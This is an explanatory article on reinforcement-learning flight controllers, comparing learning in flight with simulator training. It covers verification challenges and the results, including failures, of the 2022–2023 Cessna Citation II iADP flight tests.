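# Reinforcement learning for aircraft control: learning in flight versus training in a simulator

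## What can be verified when a flight controller learns

A flight control system turns commands from a pilot or an autopilot into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces. It uses a control law, a rule that computes how far each surface should move. Engineers normally derive this rule from a mathematical model of the aircraft. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries out control actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and changes its rule until the scores are high. It can do this on the aircraft in flight or beforehand in a simulator, and that choice determines what anyone can check before the learned rule controls the aircraft.

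Much of the interest in learned control laws comes from accidents in which the crew loses control of the aircraft in flight. Neumark (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, lists icing, turbulence, technical failure and crew error among the causes. Ice and damage change how an aircraft responds to its controls, and conventional control laws perform poorly after such changes.

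### The control loop and gain scheduling

Sensors measure the aircraft's rotation rates, attitude (its pitch and bank angles), airspeed and altitude. The controller compares these measurements with the command and computes a deflection for each control surface, and actuators move the surfaces. The elevator on the tail pitches the nose up or down, the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. The sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the loop repeats many times a second. The actuators lag behind the controller's output, and their speed and range are limited.

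Flight controllers usually nest several such loops. The innermost loop controls rotation rates, which react quickly to a surface deflection. Slower loops around it control attitude and then altitude. To make the aircraft climb, the altitude loop sets a higher target pitch angle, the attitude loop converts that into a target pitch rate of a few degrees per second, and the rate loop moves the elevator.

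A learned policy may replace only one of these layers. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe a learning controller for the rate loop of the Cessna Citation II, a business jet that TU Delft and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate for research. The controller tracks a pitch-rate command with the elevator and a roll-rate command with the ailerons, the rudder or both. Neumark notes that nothing in this arrangement controls the angles themselves, so the attitude can drift over time.

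A conventional controller's gains are the numbers that set how far it deflects a control surface for a given error. The right gain depends on airspeed, because the force of the air on a deflected surface grows roughly with the square of the speed. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a NASA conference paper, explains the standard remedy, gain scheduling. Engineers work out a separate set of gains for each of many combinations of airspeed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the flight computer selects the set that fits the current conditions. The gains are constant at any one flight condition, so engineers can confirm each set separately by simulating and flying the aircraft at that condition.

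Engineers design a stored set of gains for the aircraft they expect, and the gains perform worse once a control surface jams or part of a wing is missing. Jacklin observes that covering every degree of surface failure and structural damage would take infinitely many sets.

Some model-based methods need less advance knowledge. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) uses measured angular acceleration and an estimate of control effectiveness, which is the angular acceleration that a given surface deflection produces. Neumark objects that a fault is likely to change control effectiveness.

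### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

The program that learns is the *agent*. Its *state* is the set of numbers that describes the situation, such as the pitch rate, the commanded pitch rate and the angle at which the air meets the wing. Its *action* is the control output, such as an elevator deflection. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that might be zero for perfect tracking and more negative for larger errors. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, often a neural network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" and "feedback controller" for the same object, which is the right way to think of a policy for an aircraft.

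Maximising the next reward alone would make for bad flying. A hard pull on the elevator can cut the error now and cause an overshoot half a second later. The agent therefore maximises the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value function* v(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. It satisfies the recursive equation v(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)], where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible outcomes. This recursion lets the agent correct its value estimate after every step, without waiting for the end of a flight. Many flight-control methods learn both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function or its gradient and so indicates how to improve the actor.

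An agent has to *explore*, which means deliberately taking actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best, because otherwise it would never find out about better ones. In the simplest scheme, it picks a random action with a small probability at each step. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) points out that this conflicts with safety engineering. A safe system behaves predictably, but suppressing the random trials can severely limit what the agent learns. An agent often needs thousands of attempts to learn a task, and in a simulator it can simply be reset after a crash.

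Engineers can also discover in a simulator that they have rewarded the wrong thing. Neumark's example is a racing agent that is rewarded for crossing the finish line and learns to drive back and forth over it. In a simulator, engineers can notice this and rewrite the reward. They cannot rely on the mathematics of the method to rule out such problems. In their comparison of learning-based control methods, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee of closed-loop behaviour for model-free reinforcement learning, which works without an explicit model of the system's dynamics, so any assurance that the aircraft stays stable has to come from outside the method.

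### The trade-off

Neumark compares learning online, on the aircraft in flight, with learning offline, in simulation. Online learning puts a policy in control before anyone has verified its performance. Offline learning leaves time for extensive testing, but the simulation model never matches the aircraft exactly, so the agent has to be robust to the differences.

Training in a simulator does not automatically make a policy insensitive to the simulator's faults, because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that depends on those faults. Neumark discusses this as simulation optimisation bias. If the simulator leaves out the travel limits of the control surfaces, the agent may learn to command deflections that would damage a real aircraft. If the simulated centre of gravity is fixed, the policy may come to depend on that, even though the centre of gravity moves in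 real flight.

A more faithful simulator would narrow the gap between simulation and flight, but it would slow training. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) reports that training a reinforcement-learning controller takes thousands to millions of simulations, which favours simple, fast models, and describes the level of fidelity needed as an open research question. One compromise is to begin training on a textbook-level model and refine the policy on a more faithful one.

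An online learner avoids this problem because its data come from the aircraft as it is, including any damage. But the policy that will be flying the aircraft ten minutes after take-off does not exist at take-off, because it depends on the manoeuvres, gusts and sensor noise of those ten minutes. Engineers therefore cannot inspect the finished policy before the flight, but they can check other things. Konatala and colleagues carried out a long programme of checks on their online learner before it flew, so Neumark's claim that nobody can verify and validate such a controller in advance is too strong if taken literally.

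### The algorithm, the software and the policy

Konatala and colleagues use "verification" to mean the analysis and testing that confirm a control algorithm performs as designed and that software and hardware implement it correctly. They use "validation" to mean testing whether the controller does its intended job, first with real hardware in a ground test and ultimately in flight. A controller can pass verification and still fail validation. According to Jacklin, the most common reason is poorly stated requirements, where the software does exactly what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. The finish-line reward is an example of this mistake.

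For a controller that learns, verification has three possible objects.

Mathematicians can verify some properties of the learning algorithm without any flight data. For example, they can prove that Q-learning, a classic method that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges in the long run. Such proofs are useful, but they guarantee less than a pilot would want. Jacklin examines Lyapunov's method, the usual tool for adaptive controllers. The analyst looks for a function of the aircraft's state that is positive everywhere except at the desired state and never increases as the aircraft moves. If one exists, disturbances do not grow without limit. The proof requires a mathematical description of the aircraft, which damage may invalidate. It also doesn't establish how fast learning converges, and a damaged aircraft could go out of control in five seconds while the algorithm needs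 up to a minute to find the right control law.

The software can also be verified. Konatala and colleagues generated C code automatically from their controller design, ran it in simulation in place of the original, and checked that the two performed alike. This kind of check finds coding and conversion errors. It works as well for controllers that learn as for those that don't, because a learning algorithm's code stays fixed while the numbers it computes change.

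The policy is the hard part to verify. Once training ends and engineers freeze the parameters and switch off random exploration, the same input always produces the same output, and van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that verification in absolute terms should then be possible. Their toy example, an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift, shows that some requirements cannot be checked from the policy alone. One requirement is that the controller never shifts down from first gear. An engineer can check this with only the policy, by going through the states with the car in first gear and seeing whether the action is ever "down". Another requirement is that the engine never exceeds 6,000 revolutions per minute. Checking this also takes a model of the car, because engine speed depends on what the car does after each shift.

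Aircraft requirements divide the same way. "Never command more than 15 degrees of elevator" concerns the policy alone, but "never stall" and nearly every other requirement that matters in flight concern the policy and the aircraft together. Freezing a policy makes it testable, but most of the tests run on a model of the aircraft, and their results are only as good as that model. The tests also cover only a sample of cases, because trying five values of each of ten uncertain quantities in every combination would take almost ten million simulation runs. Jacklin makes the point more generally: a full sweep of this sort soon becomes intractable, and a sparse one leaves large regions unexplored.

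If the policy keeps learning in flight, each update invalidates the earlier checks. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose runtime verification, in which a separate monitor examines each change to the policy, or intercepts a forbidden action and forces a different choice. Such a monitor is easy to build for the first-gear rule, but to enforce a rule about consequences it has to predict what the vehicle will do next. It therefore also needs a model, which may be as wrong as any simulator after the vehicle is damaged.

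### Two meanings of "offline"

Neumark calls learning online if it happens on the real aircraft and offline if it happens in a simulation. In much of the machine-learning literature, including *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026), offline learning means learning from a stored dataset with no further interaction, and any training by continuous interaction with an environment counts as online. A policy trained in a flight simulator is therefore offline by Neumark's definition and online by the other. Some papers mix the two definitions. *A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (Sönmez, Rutherford and Valavanis, 2024) defines learning as offline if the agent stays fixed once training is over, but illustrates it with a diagram of a policy trained on a collected dataset.

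An engineer can test a candidate policy by flying it in a simulator, subject to the simulator's errors, but a dataset records only what an earlier controller or pilot did. If no logged flight went below 80 metres per second, the logs contain no evidence about what the elevator does at 70, and a policy that flies at that speed relies on extrapolation. This limits evaluation as well as training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that finding a policy's true value usually takes interaction with the environment, which the stored-data setting rules out. Statistical estimates can be made from the logs, but they are often biased or highly variable. The same text warns that later using the real system to fine-tune a policy trained from logs is "not a loophole around safety". Once the policy collects new data, it is part of an online control system.

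In flight-control research, "offline" usually means that a policy is trained in a simulator and stays fixed in flight. A table of results does not always show whether the policy was fixed. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) describes a learning supervisor that adjusts the commands to a small fixed-wing drone's autopilot. The supervisor's value table keeps changing during the benchmark episodes used to score it, so the scores are evidence about a learning process rather than a single policy. The paper acknowledges that they mix adaptation with tracking quality.

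### A worked example

An "aircraft" with one variable is enough to show how both approaches can fail. Let x be the error in pitch rate, in degrees per second, and let u be the control input. One unit of control changes the error by b over one time step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

The number b plays the part of control effectiveness. The controller does not have access to b itself, only to an estimate of it, b̂. It applies the input that would cancel the whole error in one step if the estimate were right, u(t) = −x(t)/b̂. Putting this into the first equation gives

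x(t+1) = (1 − b/b̂)·x(t)

Everything now depends on the ratio b/b̂. Starting from an error of 8 degrees per second:

| b/b̂ | Multiplier per step | Error over the first four steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The error vanishes at once |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 | It halves each step, with alternating sign |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27, 40.5 | It grows, with alternating sign |
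| −1 | 2 | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | It doubles each step |

The error shrinks whenever the ratio of the control surface's actual power to its estimated power is between 0 and 2. At 1.5, the surface is 50% more powerful than estimated, so each correction overshoots, but by less than the error being corrected. At 2.5, it overshoots by more than that error. At −1, the estimate has the wrong sign, and every correction pushes the aircraft further from the command.

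Ordinary changes in airspeed can produce these ratios. Control force is roughly proportional to the square of airspeed, so if a controller's b̂ is fixed at the correct value for 90 metres per second, the ratio would be 1.5 at about 110 metres per second and 2.5 at about 142. Gain scheduling is used to adjust b̂ for such changes.

A more cautious controller could correct only a fraction k of the error each step, using u = −k·x/b̂. The multiplier becomes 1 − k·b/b̂, and with k = 0.2 the error shrinks for any ratio b/b̂ between 0 and 10. However, the correction is slow, since even a perfect estimate removes only a fifth of the error per step. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the error grows for every positive k. Some online learners start out cautious in this way. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes simulations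 in which the network weights begin close to zero, which gives a low-gain control law at first and limits the harm from inaccurate early updates.

The controller can also be wrong about when its control takes effect. Suppose the control acts one step late, as it might with a slow actuator, and the controller again tries to remove the whole error. Even with b̂ exactly right, the error now cycles endlessly through 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0. The ratio of 1.5, which was harmless without the delay, makes the swings grow by about 22 per cent a step. Real controllers show the same interaction. According to *Linear Stability Analysis of an INDI Pitch-Rate Controller under Model Mismatch* (2026), the stability margin of an INDI loop depends on how errors in control effectiveness, actuator behaviour, signal filtering and inertia enter the loop.

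A simulator can supply the wrong b̂. Training favours a policy that suits the simulator's value of b, even if b̂ is only implicit in the weights of a neural network. Every test in the same simulator then has a ratio of 1, so the error vanishes in every run, but these runs provide no information about an aircraft whose true ratio is 2.5. Tests on models with other values of b are more useful because they reveal the range of ratios that the policy tolerates, although they cannot show whether the aircraft falls inside that range.

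An online estimate can be just as wrong. The simplest way to estimate b in flight is to divide the measured change in x by the control input that caused it. Say the true b is 1 and sensor noise adds −0.2 to the measured change. After an input of 2, the measured change is 1.8 and the estimate is 0.9, which is perfectly usable. After an input of 0.1, the measured change is −0.1 and the estimate is −1, the bottom row of the table. (An estimate close to zero would be worse still, since the controller divides by it.)

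A controller that is performing well makes only small inputs, which give the estimator little information. Jacklin describes this effect in adaptive controllers generally. Near the optimum, the identification algorithm starts to relate tiny control changes to measurement noise, and learning diverges. Averaging over many measurements reduces the problem. Engineers can also add a deliberate disturbance to the control signal, which makes flight less steady, or switch learning off while the error is small.

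The online learner can recover from an estimate with the wrong sign. The error grows, which produces larger inputs, and the effect of a larger input is easier to distinguish from noise. With an input of 0.8 and the same noise as before, the estimate would be 0.75 and the ratio 1.33, safely inside the stable range. Until the estimate is corrected, though, the aircraft moves the wrong way. A frozen controller never corrects b̂, whether it was wrong from the start or became wrong when the elevator was damaged. At a ratio of −1, the error keeps doubling until the actuator reaches its limit or the pilot disconnects the system.

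## Learning in flight: the Cessna Citation II tests of 2022 and 2023

Between November 2022 and December 2023, researchers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and TU Delft flew a Cessna Citation II with a controller that began each trial with no model of how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces and had to learn this in the air. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe the first 21 trials in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, and believe these were the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in the automatic flight control of a CS-25 aircraft, the European certification category for large aeroplanes.

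The method is incremental approximate dynamic programming, or iADP. Like the one-variable controller in the worked example above, it depends on an estimate of control effectiveness. Two of its failures in flight happened because that estimate had the wrong sign.

### Estimating the aircraft's response

An aircraft's dynamics are nonlinear, but over a few milliseconds they are close to linear. iADP therefore models only small changes. Let X be the state, δ the deflection of the control surfaces, and Δ the change since the previous time step. The incremental model is

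ΔX(t+1) ≈ F·ΔX(t) + G·Δδ(t)

The matrix F describes how a change in the state carries over to the next step. G is the control effectiveness matrix, the counterpart of b in the worked example. The pitch controller uses pitch rate, angle of attack and elevator position. The roll controller uses roll rate, yaw rate, the sideslip angle (how far the nose points away from the direction of flight) and the positions of the ailerons and rudder. Working with changes helps in practice because a constant sensor error cancels out of the difference between two readings.

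A standard algorithm called recursive least squares estimates F and G during flight. At each step it predicts the change in the state from its current estimates, compares this with the measured change, and corrects the estimates in proportion to the prediction error ε:

new estimate = old estimate + K·ε, with K = Φw / (λ + wᵀΦw)

Here w contains the latest changes in state and control, and Φ is a matrix that represents the uncertainty of the current estimates. The algorithm makes larger corrections where the uncertainty is larger. After each correction, it reduces Φ in the directions about which w carried information, then divides the whole matrix by λ, the forgetting factor. Since λ is slightly below 1, the division raises the uncertainty a little. Without this division, Φ would shrink towards zero and the estimates would stop responding to new data.

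The same division causes trouble in steady flight, when w is close to zero and adds no new information to reduce Φ. Φ then grows at every step until the estimator overreacts to sensor noise. Preventing this requires *persistent excitation*, control inputs that keep varying in enough different ways to distinguish the effects of F from those of G in the data. In the Citation flights, the controller added a small sine wave to the deflection it had calculated.

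### From cost to control command

Instead of a reward to maximise, iADP has a cost to minimise. The cost of one step is

c(t) = e(t)ᵀ·Q·e(t) + δ(t)ᵀ·R·δ(t)

where e is the difference between the measured and the commanded rotation rate. The weights Q and R set the balance between accurate tracking and small deflections. For the pitch controller Q was 50 and R was 1. For the roll controller Q was 40, and R made rudder deflection 200 times as expensive as aileron deflection.

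The controller also needs an estimate of the costs still to come. iADP assumes that this cost-to-go is a quadratic function of the state, V(X) = XᵀPX, where the state now includes the commanded rate as well. The kernel matrix P has to be positive definite, meaning that V is above zero for every state except zero, so that the function has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. P should satisfy the recursive equation that every value function satisfies:

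X(t)ᵀ·P·X(t) = c(t) + γ·X(t+1)ᵀ·P·X(t+1)

Each moment of flight supplies one such equation. The controller computes the right-hand side from the observed cost, the predicted next state and its old P. It then fits a new P on the left-hand side to match those values over a window of recent data.

With P, F and G in hand, the controller looks for the change in deflection that makes the total cost smallest. For one state and one control surface, the part of the cost that the new command can influence is

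J(Δδ) = R·(δ + Δδ)² + γ·P·(X + F·ΔX + G·Δδ)²

where δ is the previous deflection. The first term is the price of deflecting the surface, and the second is the discounted cost-to-go from the predicted next state. Setting the derivative with respect to Δδ to zero and solving gives

Δδ = −[R·δ + γ·G·P·(X + F·ΔX)] / (R + γ·G²·P)

The full matrix formula has the same structure. If R were zero, γ and P would cancel, leaving −(X + F·ΔX)/G. This is the controller of the worked example, which is meant to remove the whole error in one step. A positive R makes the correction smaller and pulls the surface back towards zero deflection.

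An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a wrong estimate of G. Suppose the pitch rate has been steady at 2 degrees per second when it should be zero, and the elevator is at zero. Let P be 50, γ 0.4 and R 1. By convention, a positive elevator deflection pitches the nose down. Each degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 0.5 degrees per second over one step, so the true G is −0.5. With that value, the formula gives a deflection of 3.3 degrees, and the error falls to 0.33 degrees per second. If the estimate of G is +0.5 instead, the formula gives −3.3 degrees, and the error rises to 3.67 degrees per second.

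An error in P can be just as harmful. The formula finds the point where the cost curve is level, which is the lowest point only if R + γ·G²·P is positive. In this example the expression is negative when P is below −10, and the formula then returns the deflection with the highest cost.

### A horizon of two steps and a memory of a quarter-second

Konatala and colleagues publish the nominal settings in their verification paper. Both controllers use a very low discount factor, γ = 0.4. A cost one step ahead counts for 40 per cent of its value, a cost two steps ahead for 16 per cent, and a cost three steps ahead for about 6 per cent. The weights sum to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, so a constant cost counts as if it lasted about 1.7 steps.

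The cost-to-go is a sum over an infinite future, but nearly all of its weight falls on the next few steps. The effective horizon is less than two milliseconds if a step is one cycle of the 1,000 Hz control loop, and still only about 83 milliseconds if it is one cycle of the 20 Hz loop that updates P.

Such a short horizon helps because errors in F and G compound when predicting several steps ahead, and discounting makes the cost-to-go less sensitive to them. Zhou, van Kampen and Chu give another reason in *Incremental Approximate Dynamic Programming for Nonlinear Flight Control Design*, based on earlier simulations of an F-16 fighter. The excitation signal adds to the cost, and its contribution accumulates over future steps and biases the estimate of P. In one of their examples, they set the discount factor to 0.2.

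The pitch controller's forgetting factor is 0.99593, which gives a memory of about 1/(1 − 0.99593), or 246 samples. At 1,000 samples a second, this is a quarter of a second. The roll controller's factor of 0.99544 gives 219 samples. Data one second old have less than 2 per cent of the weight of new data. The short memory should let the model adapt quickly to a sudden change in the aircraft, but it also leaves the estimator little data for averaging out noise.

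### Reinforcement learning or adaptive control?

Most of this will be familiar to control engineers. A self-tuning regulator, a classical kind of adaptive controller, also identifies a linear model by recursive least squares and recomputes a linear control law from it. Self-adjusting controllers of other kinds flew on the X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s. Once F, G and P are fixed, the iADP policy is a linear formula with a modest number of coefficients and no neural network. Zhou and colleagues point out that minimising a quadratic cost for a linear system is the linear-quadratic regulator problem of optimal control theory.

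The controller uses reinforcement learning to obtain P. iADP fits P to costs observed in flight, whereas a conventional design would calculate it from the model by solving an equation. Each new estimate builds partly on the previous one, as in temporal-difference methods in reinforcement learning. The controller alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it. Zhou and colleagues also treat persistent excitation as the form of exploration in this problem. The thesis *Design of Reinforcement Learning based Incremental Flight Control Laws*, which developed the controller on a simulated Citation, describes it as a combination of reinforcement learning, optimal control and an incremental model identified online.

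That description seems fair, although the reinforcement-learning part contributes rather little when the discount factor is 0.4. A controller that looks about two steps ahead depends mostly on its estimate of what the control surfaces will do next, and that estimate comes from the classical part.

The papers also call the method "model-free", although F and G are a model that the controller uses to predict. The controller needs no model in advance for the parameters it learns, but engineers tuned λ, γ, Q and R beforehand on a detailed simulation of the same aircraft.

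Konatala and colleagues chose iADP partly because they expected it to be easier to verify than the alternatives. It has few parameters, most of them have a physical meaning, and it learns from little data. Neural networks, which related methods such as IDHP use, can represent a more complicated cost-to-go but need more data and computing power. In *Stability Analysis for Incremental Adaptive Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors*, Li and van Kampen (2023) prove that a closely related algorithm converges, and they analyse its stability when its estimates contain errors. The flights are good evidence about a small, mostly linear learner like iADP, but much weaker evidence about a neural network doing the same job.

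### How a trial ran

Pilots first brought the aircraft into steady, trimmed flight at a true airspeed of 91 to 106 metres per second and an altitude of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. The controller then took over either pitch or roll, but not both. Its parameters started afresh in every trial, so no learning carried over. The computer generated the commands for the controller to follow, and the controller had no advance information about them.

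For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the computer moved the control surfaces in a fixed pattern, without input from the controller, while recursive least squares estimated F and G. For pitch, the pattern was a "3-2-1-1" manoeuvre, a series of elevator steps in alternating directions that last three, two, one and one units of time. Engineers had used it successfully to identify the Citation's dynamics in earlier flights.

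In the *sequential* approach, the controller then fixed F and G, learned P, and flew the test manoeuvre with all three fixed. In the first fully successful pitch trial, model learning took the first 20 seconds. During the training phase, from 20 to 60 seconds, the controller was already moving the elevator, but it updated P only in the last five seconds, using data from the preceding 20 seconds. From 60 to 100 seconds, the aircraft followed the commanded pitch rate.

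In the *continuous* approach, the controller closed the loop after the opening excitation and went on updating F, G and P while it flew.

The distinction matters for verification because a sequential trial produces a fixed policy that engineers could in principle inspect before letting it fly the aircraft, while a continuous trial never has a finished policy. The engineers used sequential trials to check one part of the learner at a time, examining the identified models after a flight before using them in a later trial.

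Computing speed was also a constraint, because each step of the main loop had to finish within one millisecond. The engineers had to optimise the large matrix operations to meet this limit. The update of P was too slow for the main loop, so it ran at 20 Hz.

### What the crew could do if it went wrong

The Citation's safety did not depend on the learning controller, because the pilots could override it. In 't Veld, Mulder and Looye (2018), in *Flight Tests on fault-tolerant autopilot control laws in laboratory aircraft Citation II*, describe the experimental fly-by-wire system, through which a research computer can move the control surfaces. The system uses the ordinary autopilot's motors, which act on the control cables through a friction clutch. The pilots keep their normal control columns and can overpower the clutch by hand, or press the autopilot disconnect switch and fly the aircraft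 conventionally. A cockpit panel has separate switches for roll, pitch and yaw, and a fourth that gives the experimental computer control of the selected channels.

This system is meant to test uncertified control software, so its designers had to get it certified without any control software. They did this by assuming that the software would behave very badly. In simulation, the largest deviation came from full deflections on all three channels at once, with yaw and roll in the same direction and the nose going down. Test pilots then flew simultaneous full deflections in every aircraft configuration and throughout the range of speeds and altitudes, and showed that the crew could disconnect the system and recover.

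This is a strong argument for allowing the experiment because it holds for any policy the learner might arrive at, but it relies on an alert pilot, an intact aircraft and enough altitude. The motors also have limited power. In *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*, an account of how DLR ran the August 2023 campaign, Weiser, Milz and colleagues (2024) count this limit as an advantage because engineers must design within it. Safety pilots could step in at any time, and the crew switched experimental controllers on and off repeatedly during a flight.

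Engineers in the cabin also had a "watchdog" display that compared the aircraft states predicted by the incremental model with the measured ones, so that they could intervene if the model deteriorated. But prediction error is an imperfect guide to whether the controller will work. In one November 2022 trial, the pitch controller tracked its command decently despite a high prediction error. Conversely, the state hardly changes over a single millisecond, so a prediction one step ahead can be accurate even if G is badly wrong.

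### The results of 36 trials

The verification paper lists every trial in the three campaigns and marks each one according to whether the response met the design specifications.

| Campaign | Pitch trials | Roll trials | Marked unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 6 | 2 | 4 (2 pitch, 2 roll) |
| August 2023 | 4 | 9 | 1 (roll) |
| December 2023 | 0 | 15 | 2 (roll) |
| Total | 10 | 26 | 7 |

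Konatala and colleagues published the later version of the flight-test paper in the *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics* in November 2024. It covers only the first two campaigns, which had five failures in 21 trials, and omits the December results.

The 29 successes in 36 trials do not establish a reliability of 81 per cent, because the engineers changed the method as they went along and marked trials generously. The first trial counts as a success although its response was oscillatory and the third trial is described as the "first success". Two of the December successes were initial checks. The team also did not verify the specification that covers steady-state error, rise time and overshoot, so trials ticked in the table may not have met numerical limits on these.

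Five of the first ten trials, which all used sequential learning, failed. After the switch to continuous learning in August 2023, only two of the remaining 26 failed. This was not a controlled comparison, since the engineers had also improved the excitation signals and gained experience by then. But the reasons for the early failures suggest that freezing the parameters was part of the problem.

### Inverted model parameters

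On one flight day in November 2022, the team ran five pitch trials. The first, third and fifth succeeded. In the second and fourth, the controller gave abnormal elevator commands and took the aircraft out of normal flight. Konatala and colleagues found that entries in G had the wrong sign at the end of the model-learning phase. The controller froze these values and used them to learn P, which was then no longer positive definite. When the test manoeuvre began, the controller at first moved the aircraft opposite to the command.

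To see whether this explained the tracking errors more generally, the researchers plotted the frozen entries of F and G from the sequential pitch trials against the tracking error in each trial. The two failed trials had large errors and estimates of G far from those in the other trials. Every entry in G should have been negative, because a positive elevator deflection lowers the pitch rate. An engineer could have spotted the mistake by checking the estimates before the controller used them.

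The third and fourth trials took place at almost the same speed (104 and 105 metres per second) and only 100 metres apart in altitude, but one produced a usable controller and the other a dangerous one. Both used the same learning algorithm, so no test of the code would have distinguished the two outcomes. They differed because of what the algorithm learned from 20 seconds of flight data.

Konatala and colleagues suspect sensor noise and delays. The estimator runs at 1,000 Hz, so it works with changes over one millisecond. An aircraft whose pitch rate is increasing by 5 degrees per second every second gains only 0.005 degrees per second in that time. Over 50 milliseconds it gains 0.25 degrees per second, fifty times as much, while the noise in the difference between two readings stays about the same. For this reason, they propose running the estimator at a lower frequency. They also propose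 penalising estimates with an impossible sign.

Sensor delays add to the difficulty. The sensors measure elevator position almost immediately and rotation rates about 15 milliseconds late, but the angle-of-attack vane has an estimated delay of 100 milliseconds. This mismatch is large compared with a memory of 246 milliseconds, though filtering may reduce it. The vane and the elevator sensor also deliver only 100 readings per second, or about 25 within that memory.

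Simulation had given little warning of this. Zhou and colleagues' early F-16 study assumed perfect sensors and no disturbances, and sampled the aircraft at 100 Hz. Konatala and colleagues had no accurate sensor models for the Citation, so they could not properly test how sensitive the algorithm was to its sensors. Even an online learner, which is supposed to avoid the gap between simulator and aircraft, needs a learning process that someone has designed. Here the engineers designed it on a simulator that did not reproduce the measurements the algorithm would have to learn from.

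The short memory may have contributed as well. If the November flights used a forgetting factor close to the published one, the frozen model depended almost entirely on the last second of the 20-second learning phase. Unless the elevator was still moving strongly then, most of the data behind the estimate would have been uninformative. Konatala and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but they report that the parameters were unstable after the 3-2-1-1 manoeuvre and that the moment of freezing mattered a great deal.

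With continuous learning, the estimates of G still varied widely in the August 2023 flights, but the controller could compensate and kept control of the aircraft. One likely reason is that continuous learning allows the kind of recovery seen in the worked example, which is impossible with a frozen model.

These failures also weaken the same paper's claim that the algorithm tolerates sensor signals with mismatches or reversed signs and fails only if a sensor breaks down completely, because no sensor had broken down in November 2022.

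### Departures from level flight

Roll was harder to learn than pitch. The Citation's spiral mode is slightly unstable, so without corrections the aircraft slowly rolls away from wings-level flight. Nothing corrects the roll during the opening excitation, which lasts 20 seconds or more.

Both roll trials in November 2022 failed. The 3-2-1-1 pattern on the ailerons produced an asymmetric response, and the aircraft deviated from level flight before the controller's parameters had converged. By the time the controller could act, the error was too large.

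For the August 2023 tests, the team replaced the pattern with doublets, pairs of equal deflections in opposite directions, and shortened the learning phases. This kept the wings level during model learning in the next trial, and the model's predictions were good. But the training phase was now too short. The controller froze P before it had converged, and the aircraft again left level flight. The trial table lists a short model-learning phase as the cause instead. The engineers needed phases long enough for the controller to learn but short enough to keep the aircraft from drifting.

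No sequential roll trial succeeded. The team moved to continuous learning, and all eight remaining roll trials that August met the specifications, as did three pitch trials. In one trial that Konatala and colleagues examine closely, the model's prediction error for some states began to grow after 30 seconds, probably because of sharp control inputs when the loop closed at 20 seconds, but the aircraft still followed the commanded roll rate well.

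### Flaps and landing gear

An adaptive controller should cope with changes in an aircraft's behaviour. The team used flaps and landing gear as a safe substitute for damage. Flaps change the airflow over the wing and the effect of the ailerons, and lowering the landing gear shifts mass and alters lateral stability.

In August 2023 the pilots set each configuration and trimmed the aircraft before they engaged the controller. The controller learned to track roll-rate commands in normal configuration (twice), with the gear down, with 15 degrees of flap and with 40 degrees of flap, and the settings stayed the same throughout. Tracking with 15 degrees of flap resembled the normal configuration. The difference was more noticeable with the gear down and with 40 degrees of flap, and 40 degrees of flap also made the response oscillate.

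Konatala and colleagues then measured how much the learned matrices differed between trials by summing the size of the difference between corresponding matrices over time. P and F differed most between the normal configuration and 40 degrees of flap, and much less between the two normal trials. G varied so much that it was hard to compare, though it too seemed to differ most for full flaps and lowered gear.

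This is reasonable evidence that the controller learned something different about each configuration, but not that the aircraft needed a different controller for each. To test that, the team would have had to freeze the parameters from a normal trial and use them to fly with the flaps down. As the worked example showed, a fixed controller can tolerate a considerable error in control effectiveness, so a policy learned in the normal configuration might have managed 15 degrees of flap without adapting. It is also hard to tell how much the matrices vary by chance, because the team flew only one trial in each changed configuration and repeated the normal one only once.

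The December campaign repeated these tests. The verification paper overlays the August and December responses for the normal configuration, lowered gear and 15 degrees of flap, but not for the 40-degree trials. The overlaid responses look very similar, which is a useful result for a controller that starts from scratch each time.

In the last six trials, the pilots changed the configuration while the controller was engaged and learning:

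| Change during the trial | Trials | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gear down, then up | 1 | 1 |
| Flaps from 0 to 15 degrees and back | 3 | 3 |
| Flaps from 0 to 15 to 40 degrees and back in the same stages | 2 | 0 |

In one of the 15-degree trials, the flaps went down at about 60 seconds and came up again at about 100. The change had no visible effect on tracking.

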